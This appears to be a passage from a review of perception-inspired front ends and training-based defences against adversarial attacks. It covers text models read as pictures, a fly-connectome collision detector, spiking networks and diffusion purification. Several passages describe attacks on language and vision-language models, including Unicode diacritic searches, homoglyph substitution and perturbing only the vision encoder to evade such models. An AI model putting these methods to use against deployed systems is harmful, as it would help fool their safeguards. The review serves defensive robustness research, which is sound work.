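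These are the results with noise in the second layer. The attack budget was 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy | Full | Per-unit | Plain | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Reduced contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

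The shape of the noise clearly mattered at equal strength. Noise shaped by motion blur more than doubled accuracy on motion-blurred pictures, which plain noise did not improve. A vision transformer on CIFAR-10 also benefited somewhat from structured noise. But stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and the strength that best resisted white-box attacks was too high for most corruptions.

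The white-box figures need some caution because Preble and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the noise. Full noise is strongest in the directions that an attack uses, so it could distort a gradient computed from one draw more than plain noise does. Repeating the attack with averaged gradients might narrow the gap.

The useful noise shape didn't come from biology either. The method needs pairs of clean and altered inputs to work out which directions require noise, and Preble and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model realistic neuronal noise. VOneNet's noise is independent in each unit, so it lacks the correlations that made full noise so effective in their experiments.

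The advantage also depended on where the noise was added. With noise in the first layer, the closest match to a front end, accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10 was 56% with per-unit noise, 50% with plain noise and 49% with full noise. Full noise did best only at the largest budget, 0.20. Against weak and moderate attacks, Gaussian noise added directly to the image did as well as structured noise in later layers.

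## Does the idea carry over to text, motion and multimodal models?

A little noise leaves a picture or a recording recognisable. A character can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so an attacker who alters text is usually limited to a certain number of edits. People can still read badly misspelt text, and researchers have built two front ends that imitate this ability. One ignores the order of the letters inside a word, and the other turns the text into a picture.

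### Ignoring the order of the inner letters

People can usually read a word with jumbled letters if the first and last stay in place. The semi-character encoding, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds this into the input. It represents a word of $l$ characters by three lists of numbers:

$$\Big[\,\mathbf{w}_1,\;\; \mathbf{w}_l,\;\; \sum_{j=2}^{l-1}\mathbf{w}_j\,\Big].$$

Each $\mathbf{w}_j$ has 66 entries, one for every possible character, with a 1 for the character at position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The third list therefore counts the inner letters without recording their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" get the same encoding. So do "trial" and "trail", and software has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

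*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) used this encoding to protect classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. A small recurrent network predicts the intended word from each encoded one, and the classifier receives the corrected sentence. The encoding is fixed, but the network is trained on deliberately misspelt reviews, so this is only partly a fixed front end. The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, the system can pass the original spelling through, use a second network with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

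The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with an adjacent letter on the keyboard. For single-edit attacks, the researchers tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. This search needs no gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate the results. For two-edit attacks, they kept the most damaging first edit and then searched for a second, so they could have missed the worst pair. The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

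| Accuracy on film reviews (Pruthi and colleagues) | No attack | One swap | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 64.1% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 69.2% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 84.5% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition with a second network | 89.3% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition with a neutral word | 88.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

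With the neutral word, swapping letters has no effect, because the encoding stays the same. Even a better search for attacks cannot find a swap that works. Filters for images and sound rarely block a type of perturbation completely. Adding or dropping letters does change the encoding, so the protection against those edits is only partial.

The most accurate word recogniser was not the most robust. Using the second network reduced the word error rate from 10.6% to 6.9%, but the neutral word protected slightly better against mixed edits. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, which is the number of different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive, divided by the number of edits tried. Sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the second network and 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged. A front end that always makes the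 same mistake lets the attacker produce fewer different inputs than one that makes fewer but more varied mistakes.

The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and could not change common function words. These rules keep the text readable (in a small human check, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment), but they also match the encoding's assumptions. The study did not test changes to first letters, which the encoding treats as reliable.

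On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, using the neutral word raised accuracy after two edits from 31% to 82.5%. But it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced correctly spelt names.

### Reading text as a picture

Most language models split text into subword tokens, which are common words and fragments from a fixed list. With a typical list, "language" is a single token but "langauge" becomes four, so a typo that a reader barely notices gives the model a very different input.

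*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) replaces tokens with pictures. A fixed procedure draws each sentence as a greyscale image and cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices. The rest of the system is trained. A small convolutional layer converts each slice into a list of numbers, and a standard translation network takes these in place of tokens.

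BLEU measures translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. On clean talks in seven languages, the visual models scored between 1.3 points below and 1.5 points above well-tuned subword models.

The two approaches differed much more on altered text. Several Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same but have different character codes. When Salesky and colleagues replaced every Cyrillic letter that had a Latin look-alike with that look-alike, the visual model's translations from Russian hardly got worse, while the subword model's score fell towards zero. If a font draws two characters identically, the visual model receives the same picture for both, so it is as fully protected against this substitution as the semi-character encoding is against swaps.

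Adding the optional vowel marks to Arabic text lowered the visual model's score by at most 4 BLEU points and the subword model's by up to 31. The visual model scored 25.9 on German with scrambled inner letters, and the subword model scored 1.9. The visual model's advantage was smaller when digits replaced letters, as in "h4nche", since readers recognise many of these substitutions by convention more than by shape.

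Gains on naturally messy text were also modest, unlike the dramatic results on text to which the experimenters had added noise. On German comments from Reddit, the visual model scored 20.4, the subword model 18.2, and a model that reads one character at a time 20.7. On Japanese comments, the visual model led with 5.2, against 4.3 for the subword model and 3.7 for the character model.

Later work extended the method from translation to general language models. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) found its model more robust than BERT to most kinds of spelling noise, especially look-alike characters. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate image, which makes it easier for a model to generate text one word at a time.

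*MIXAR* (2026) reports that pixel-based models kept 54% to 83% of their clean accuracy at an attack ratio of 0.1, while models with tokenizers kept 26% to 56%. The pixel-based models have a clear advantage, but their losses are surprisingly large, because the rendered text looks almost the same even at a ratio of 1.0, which replaces every character that has a look-alike. Small differences between letter shapes must therefore affect the network much more than they affect a reader, which is a familiar problem with image classifiers.

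Multimodal models can already read printed words in images, so they don't need a new visual system to take text in that form. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) turned instructions into images and fine-tuned existing models to follow them. One model with three billion parameters averaged 37.8% on five language tests, against 37.3% with ordinary text input, and processed less than a quarter as many tokens. But on one of those tests, MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic knowledge, its score fell from 61.9% with text to 52.5% with images. Xing and colleagues also report that altering characters, words or the appearance of the text reduced performance less with images than with text tokens.

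### Attacking the picture with accents

The noise in Salesky's experiments was random or followed fixed rules, so the results concern distribution shift and not adversarial robustness. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial robustness. The attacker can't set pixels directly, because the system draws the picture from the text itself. But the attacker can change a few pixels by adding marks to the text, such as accents, that Unicode, the standard system of character codes, attaches to the preceding letter.

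The attack uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 32 random ways to place up to five marks, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that do more damage. It only needs the model's outputs, so the drawing step doesn't have to be differentiable. Ten rounds were enough to produce these results:

| System | Clean score | Score with up to five marks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation directly from pictures of text | 57.9 | 24.5 |
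| Translation after optical character recognition | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Toxic-comment classifier after optical character recognition | 87.6 | 31.8 |

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text back into characters. The classifier's scores are percentages of correct answers. The translation scores use chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the output with those in a reference translation.

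The first row shows a German version of the visual translation system described above. Ordinary vowel marks, even throughout the text, lowered the Arabic version's score by at most 4 BLEU points. The languages and scores differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a few well-chosen marks clearly do far more harm than many ordinary ones. A longer search could lower the scores further.

People could still read the altered text. Boucher and colleagues asked 200 people whether 12 altered sentences were toxic, and between 80% and 99.5% answered correctly for each sentence. Removing all accents before drawing the text would stop this attack but also discard information that many languages need.

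### Changes of wording

Neither front end can detect an attack made of correctly spelt words. Pruthi and colleagues describe earlier attacks that replaced a word with a synonym or added a distracting sentence to a passage. A word recogniser should pass such text on unchanged, and an image of the text would show the new wording. Xing and colleagues report that a model that reads text as images copes better with changed words. If so, the reason must be something other than the front end, perhaps the model's additional training.

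Large language models already handle some misspellings without a special front end. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that most popular models treat many look-alike characters as the originals. Others still cause errors, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. A visual front end might help with those, but it would not stop a malicious instruction in plain English.

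### A collision detector wired like a fly

A fly's visual system has to detect approaching objects quickly and with very little energy. Researchers have charted its wiring in unusual detail, down to the connections between individual neurons, in a map called a connectome. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used this map to build a model with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections, and trained it to estimate motion in scenes from an animated film. Training could adjust only 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, because the map fixed everything else.

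Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, used this model as a front end for collision detection. They froze it and trained a small back end to predict whether an approaching sphere or cube would hit the observer. The back end was trained on the responses of the model's T4 and T5 cells, which detect moving bright and dark edges.

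The researchers generated the videos with software that calculates how each pixel depends on the pattern on the object's surface. This let them compute gradients through the scene, the fly model and the back end together. They optimised the surface pattern, so the perturbation grew and moved with the object as a painted pattern would. The budgets apply to an internal variable of the optimisation and can't be compared with the brightness budgets in earlier sections.

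They also built two controls. The "full control" has the same cell types and equations as the fly model, but training set the strength and sign of its connections, and it has five times as many connections. The "pruned control" is a trimmed version with about as many connections as the fly model. The other comparisons were RAFT, a much larger standard network for estimating motion, and a small convolutional network that processes two frames at a time. The scores below are accuracies averaged over a range of perturbation sizes.

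| Average accuracy (Garcia-Duran and colleagues) | Fly model | Pruned control | Full control | Two-frame network | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the object | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 56.9% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 59.2% | 79.3% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 37.9% | 61.6% | 53.7% | 38.5% | 76.6% |

The fly model coped well with all six common corruptions in the study: noise on the object, noise on the whole frame, simulated photon noise, flicker, camera shake and fog. It failed under optimised patterns, including those from an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs. It was the least robust of the three related models under every adversarial attack. At least one control also beat it on nearly every common corruption, usually by a small margin.

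It is probably steady in noise because each simulated neuron takes time to react, which averages out changes that last only a frame. Both controls share this slow response. The convolutional network, which has no fly wiring, also became more robust to every common corruption when Garcia-Duran and colleagues gave it five or ten frames instead of two.

The fly model does need less computation, about a quarter as much as the full control and roughly 1/150,000 as much as RAFT. But the pruned control needs just as little, so the saving comes from having few connections and doesn't require the fly's particular arrangement of them.

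The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wiring, because training could adjust 1.5 million parameters in the pruned control but only 734 in the fly model. The study also used only one trained copy of each network. The fly model was a hybrid, because no single published copy had the right direction preference in every type of T4 and T5 cell.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested ten copies of the same fly model on a simpler task, judging which way a striped pattern was moving. At contrasts of 0.5 and below, reversing the model's answer took a perturbation of 0.21 to 0.27 times the pattern's contrast. A convolutional network with the same number of parameters needed only 0.13 to 0.14 times the contrast in the best-sampled tests, but larger convolutional networks came close to the fly model and sometimes exceeded it. Random noise as strong as the successful attacks never reversed the answer in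 660 attempts. The fly model's small advantage over a network of equal size doesn't appear in the collision study, where the two-frame network did slightly better than the fly model under PGD.

### The same failure as an illusion

Reverse-phi is an illusion in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark at each step and appears to move backwards. People, macaques and flies all experience it. A classic model of motion detection, the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator, explains why. The detector compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues applied this to pairs of points on lines running outwards from the centre of view:

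$$g(\tau) = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle.$$

$C_i$ is the brightness at the inner point minus the scene's average brightness, $C_j$ is the same for the outer point, $\tau$ is the delay, and the brackets denote an average over pairs and time. Suppose a bright edge of value 1 crosses the inner point and then the outer one, and both points are otherwise at 0. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so $g$ is positive, which indicates an approaching object. If the edge turns dark between the two points, its value at the outer point is −1 and $g$ becomes negative, as if the object were shrinking.

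The researchers inverted the object's contrast at regular intervals, and the predicted probability of a hit, $g$, dropped at each inversion and then recovered. Adversarial patterns lowered $g$ to similar values without any contrast inversion.

They then optimised patterns to minimise $g$ without using the fly model. The predicted probability of a hit fell to about 0.3, but stayed above 0.8 when they maximised $g$ instead. Reversing this one property of the video is therefore enough to make the model miss many collisions.

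Distance from the training data alone can't explain the failure. The researchers searched for the smallest further change that restored the right answer, and the restored patterns were just as far from the training patterns as the adversarial ones.

The evidence from the model's neurons is weaker. Across T4 and T5 cells, responses to the adversarial patterns had a correlation of 0.874 with responses to reverse-phi, compared with 0.864 for the restored patterns and 0.834 for the originals. These differences were statistically reliable but small, and the adversarial and restored patterns led to opposite answers.

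The illusion doesn't depend on the fly's wiring either. Dhawan found that ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task also reversed direction, though only for certain stripe widths and speeds. The fly model's response also varied with conditions, with between 1 and 46 of its 50 published copies reversing. The model failed to reproduce another illusion, in which real flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of brightness gradients. So it shares at least one of the fly's weaknesses but doesn't reliably predict all of them.

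A front end that copies biology faithfully may therefore reproduce an animal's errors along with its abilities. An attacker may be able to find those errors in published research on perception. The attack on $g$ used a textbook theory of motion vision and needed no access to the network. Nobody has tested whether these patterns would stop a real fly from noticing an approaching object.

### Spikes and events

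The units in a spiking network imitate neurons by firing a spike only when their voltage reaches a threshold. The network's input stage may turn a pixel's brightness into a rate of spikes. An event camera applies a similar threshold in hardware and outputs only the pixels whose brightness has changed by a set amount.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that units whose voltage is close to the threshold are an important source of weakness. The paper's undefended spiking network classified only 5.92% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under an FGSM attack.

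High robustness scores for spiking networks are harder to trust than low ones. Training and gradient-based attacks both have to replace the spiking threshold with a smooth approximation, and a poor approximation can weaken the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks seemed about as robust as networks with purpose-built defences. It links this to gradients that are zero for most of the input, and checks the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking. *MPD-SGR* (2025) checks for five warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack that beats a repeated one. Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking, so a gradient-free attack would be worth adding.

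### Models that combine pictures or sound with text

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a perceptual front end in a current vision-language or audio-language model with the attack computed through the front end. The closest work on vision is *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), which links a model's similarity to early visual cortex with its resistance to sycophantic manipulation, where a user pressures the model to agree with something false. The study compares existing visual representations. It doesn't add a front end or test attacks that alter pixels. Like the earlier correlations with V1, this link may not be causal.

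Images are a weak point in vision-language models. These models pass each image through a vision encoder, which turns it into a form the language model can use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes perturbations on the encoder alone, which takes much less memory and time than computing gradients through the whole system and still disrupts several models. A front end would sit just before the encoder. If it were differentiable, the attacker could include it in the calculation with little extra memory or time.

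Researchers have concentrated on other defences. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training for both the vision encoder and the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. *PDA* (2026) applies random paraphrasing and decomposition to the text and needs no retraining. A perceptual front end could be put through the same tests as *PDA*, which include PGD at $L_\infty$ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and adaptive attacks that take the randomness into account.

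For sound, the nearest evidence comes from simple audio processing. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* found that making the audio 20% louder or quieter never stopped the attack on the original file, but always stopped it after an iPhone had recorded the sound through the air. These attacks weren't designed to survive the change in volume.

To test a perceptual front end, researchers would place a filter such as R-Blur or VOneNet's simulated cortex before the vision encoder, then retrain the encoder on the altered images. Retraining could be expensive, and blurring may make small print unreadable, which matters more for a model that reads documents than for one that names objects. A useful study would therefore report reading accuracy as well as accuracy under adversarial attack, and compare both with the scores of the same encoder retrained on images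 with ordinary blur.

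## How do front ends compare with training-based defences, and do the two combine?

The designers of most of the front ends described so far trained the back end on ordinary inputs and relied on the filter to weaken an attack. Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the network instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

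The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most, and the designer solves the outer problem by finding weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, training runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of pictures, then updates the weights using the perturbed pictures.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the inner problem has an exact answer. If the correct side of the boundary is $y = \pm 1$ and the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the worst-case margin is

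$$y\,f(x) - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

Adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how much an attacker can change the output. A fixed filter reduces that sum only if the back end doesn't compensate for the filter's effect.

### Cost and blind spots

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step inner attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

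The other weakness is the set $S$. The formula gives the network no reason to resist anything outside it, such as fog or a different norm. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with visible perturbations. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of the training pictures and fine-tuned three ResNet-50 classifiers on the mixture. The networks learned to cope with patterns of a different structure, but not with patterns in new colours. Six people who saw one of these patterns over pictures from ten classes named over 93% of them correctly, even at the strongest setting. (The patterns weren't optimised against each network, so this is closer to data augmentation than to the formula above.)

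R-Blur had the advantage here, since it beat an adversarially trained network on common corruptions while losing badly to it under attack.

### How far adversarial training has got

The standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the RobustBench entry with the highest known robust accuracy was a network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. The original network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack and 87.14% on clean pictures. The best robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-100 was only 42.66%.

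Much of the improvement since 2018 came from larger networks and from extra training pictures made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. ($B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.) The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training budgets. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous design's 267 million by about one point.

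The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% model. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation is so long, but it still makes it hard to believe that scale alone will solve the problem.

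Part of the ceiling on accuracy comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their best network and got about 64% of them right. Assuming they would also have recognised every picture the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had hidden the object or turned it into something else. Without these, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. This isn't a measure of human robustness, because three people are a very small sample and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, a budget of 8/255 on such small pictures evidently can change what a person sees, and errors on those pictures shouldn't be counted as failures of a front end.

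The most notable result since then comes from a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures. It wasn't on the April 2026 leaderboard, so the AutoAttack figure comes from their own test. They trained it for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 batches per second on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 pictures, training took about 43 hours, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

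### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is the main learned alternative to a fixed filter. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. To purify an input, the software adds noise, which partly masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. An ordinary classifier can label the result without retraining.

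After the noising stage, a perturbed picture $x+\delta$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the software adds more. The noise doesn't hide the perturbation completely. On a CIFAR-10 picture with values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the cloud of noisy pictures shifts by 5.2 times the noise's standard deviation, and a good enough detector could nearly always tell the two clouds apart. More noise would hide the perturbation better, but it would also hide the object. Whatever protection the purifier gives must therefore come partly from what the diffusion model has learned about pictures.

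*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely reversed a perturbation. More often they smoothed it or redirected it into a consistent response, so purification doesn't seem to work by restoring the original input.

### The scores fell as the attacks improved

Purification is unusually hard to attack properly. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a purifier of its own, notes that removing the noise can take several hundred steps. An exact gradient has to pass through all of them, and ordinary software would run out of memory storing the intermediate results. Early evaluators therefore used approximations. These are published results for DiffPure, the best-known purifier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

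| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers, 2022, approximate gradients | about 71% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, 2024, full gradients with more steps and more averaging | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, full gradients | 42.75% |

The second and third figures come from *ADBM* (2024), which ran its attack three times on 512 pictures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another full-gradient estimate of about 46.84%. The set-ups vary, so differences of a few points between the later results may not be meaningful, but the fall from 71% certainly is.

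The last row is from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They saved only the picture and the noise at each step, then worked backwards, recomputing one step at a time to get its gradient. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. A different purifier, which uses a discrete diffusion model, kept 35.29%, and a third, built on an older kind of generative model, kept 6.08%.

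An attack that substitutes the identity function for the defence exposed the weakness of Boytsov's front end, but it works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that averaging filters, Gaussian blurs and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, while a diffusion purifier alters it substantially. An evaluator who uses this attack on a purifier will therefore overestimate the purifier's robustness.

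Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. One earlier attack had reportedly reduced accuracy to 46.88% against DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran it and averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each attacked picture, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as one random run misclassifies the picture, because purification sometimes causes errors even without an attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports the same problem with an attack on just 64 pictures, which took two days on two A100 processors.

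### The same dataset and the same budget

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the only setting where all three approaches have had a reasonably strong test. The two adversarially trained networks and the ordinary one are RobustBench entries, and the purification results are from Du and colleagues. The closest match to a perceptual front end is the multi-resolution defence, which Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated.

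| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 20 million synthetic pictures | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Adversarial training, best leaderboard entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Diffusion purification, one copy | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Diffusion purification, average of 50 copies | 93.33% | 42.75% |
| Several resolutions and voting between layers | 88.9% | 10.9% |

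The second row and the purification rows use the same classifier design, WideResNet-28-10, so comparing them is fairest. The 20 million synthetic pictures also came from a diffusion model, so using such a model to supply training pictures gave about 25 points more robustness than using one to clean inputs. The attacks differ, because AutoAttack's standard version doesn't suit a random defence, and every figure is an upper bound on robustness. But a stronger attack on the purifier could only widen the gap, unless it also lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

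The multi-resolution defence is far behind, though it isn't a typical perceptual front end. VOneNet and the retina-and-V1 model were tested mainly on ImageNet at smaller budgets, which don't match the purifier's tests, so we can't soundly rank them against purification. The comparison with adversarial training is clearer. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the retina-and-V1 model kept 3.0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained classifier kept over 40%.

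One audio result is more favourable to front ends. The speech network with noise in its cochleagram nearly matched adversarial training against very small $L_\infty$ perturbations, and it took about a sixth as long to train.

Front ends compare most favourably with training-based defences on the computation they need. Piper and colleagues report no additional training overhead for their simulated retina, because its weights are fixed. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network then classifies each picture in a single pass. Purification takes little work to add to an existing classifier if a suitable diffusion model already exists, but every picture then needs up to several hundred extra steps. The clean accuracy of 93.33% in the table also took 50 purifications per picture. With only one, it would be 89%.

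A purifier also depends on its training data. Du and colleagues found that it could protect pictures from other datasets only to the extent that those pictures resembled the ones it was trained on. A fixed filter does not depend on training data, although the back end does.

### Should the gains add?

The linear account gives a reason to expect little benefit from putting a fixed filter in front of an adversarially trained network. A linear filter followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on the raw input, so adversarial training could have chosen the same weights without the filter. The filter can only narrow the choice of weights, so the best classifier with it can't beat the best one without it on the training images. Similarly, a deep network can learn a blur in its first layer if blurring helps.

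Adding a front end to adversarial training can still help in two ways. When data is limited, the front end can prevent overfitting by restricting what the network can learn, which improves results on new pictures. It can also add random noise, which the network can't learn to produce itself. But noise makes training take more computation. If each of ten attack steps has to average over ten draws of the noise, one update takes about 100 gradient computations instead of ten.

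The design of the first layers can still affect robustness under adversarial training. Singh, Croce and Hein replaced the layer that cuts an ImageNet picture into patches with a small stack of convolutions. With this change, networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks were more robust to $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, which they had not been trained on. The new input stage sits where a perceptual front end would, but its weights are learned and not modelled on biology. VOneNet's filters would be worth trying in the same place, since adversarial training is weakest against unseen attacks.

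Adding a front end to adversarial training can also make a network less robust. If the front end obstructs the gradient, the network trains only on weak attacks. This is why adversarially trained networks that encoded each pixel as a row of on-off units were less robust than networks given adversarial training alone.

A more recent add-on shows how easily a false gain can appear. MeanSparse goes inside a network that has already had adversarial training, and blocks small variations of each feature around its average. This is a threshold, much like those in some sensory models. RobustBench lists it on three base models:

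| Base model | Alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, the front end raised the score by one to two points under AutoAttack, but PGD with a stand-in gradient for the threshold removed the gain and left the score slightly below the base model's. It is reasonable to ask for this PGD test whenever a front end is reported to add two points to adversarial training.

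Fixed filtering can also go inside a purifier. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) keeps chosen parts of the input's amplitude and phase spectra while the diffusion model rebuilds the rest. It proposes a shortened version of the denoising process for its adaptive attack, because the full gradient is so demanding to compute. Given how DiffPure's score fell, the new method's robustness needs checking with exact gradients.

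Data augmentation seems to combine better with front ends. Piper and colleagues (2025) also trained the retina-and-V1 model with an established augmentation method, and the combination scored higher on their robustness benchmark than augmentation alone. That benchmark averages accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy under attacks with tiny budgets, though, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that both improved. In Dapello's tests, augmentation helped ResNet-50 a great deal on corrupted images but hardly at all under attack, which is where VOneNet helped most. The two methods may cover different weaknesses, which would still be a good reason to use both.

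### Do larger models already have what a front end offers?

Large vision models trained on many pictures probably already have most of the robustness to ordinary distortions that a front end would add. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, on alterations such as corruptions, changes of style and overlaid patterns. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. This failure rate fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models tended to have more training data, so the two trends overlap.

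On that trend, doubling a model's size adds about four points. The retina and V1 stages together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures by about three points. The measures differ, but a designer could get a benefit of about that size by choosing a bigger network.

The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained without labels on a curated image collection and failed on 10.3% of altered pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as much web data did almost as well.

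The results are different for attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) used 20 steps of PGD to attack networks that had no adversarial training. The table shows the share of pictures each network got wrong.

| Network | 0.3/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 86.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
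| ResNet-50, pre-trained on about a billion pictures | 90.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Large vision transformer | 60.1% | 95.8% | 100% |

Pre-training on roughly a billion pictures made ResNet-50 more accurate on clean pictures but no safer under attack. The transformer did better at the smallest budget but misclassified nearly everything at a budget of one brightness step, where VOneNet still classified 30.3% of pictures correctly. The test pictures and attacks weren't the same, but a gap that wide suggests the front end added robustness that neither more data nor a newer architecture did.

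Speech results are split in the same way. With a larger recogniser, auditory features lost their advantage in ordinary noise but kept nearly all of it under a targeted attack. Both comparisons used networks that are small by current standards, and the vision models that Benz and colleagues attacked date from 2021. Putting VOneNet's filters in front of a model like DINOv2, retraining it, and attacking it with perturbations of 1/255 and 4/255 would show whether the advantage survives.
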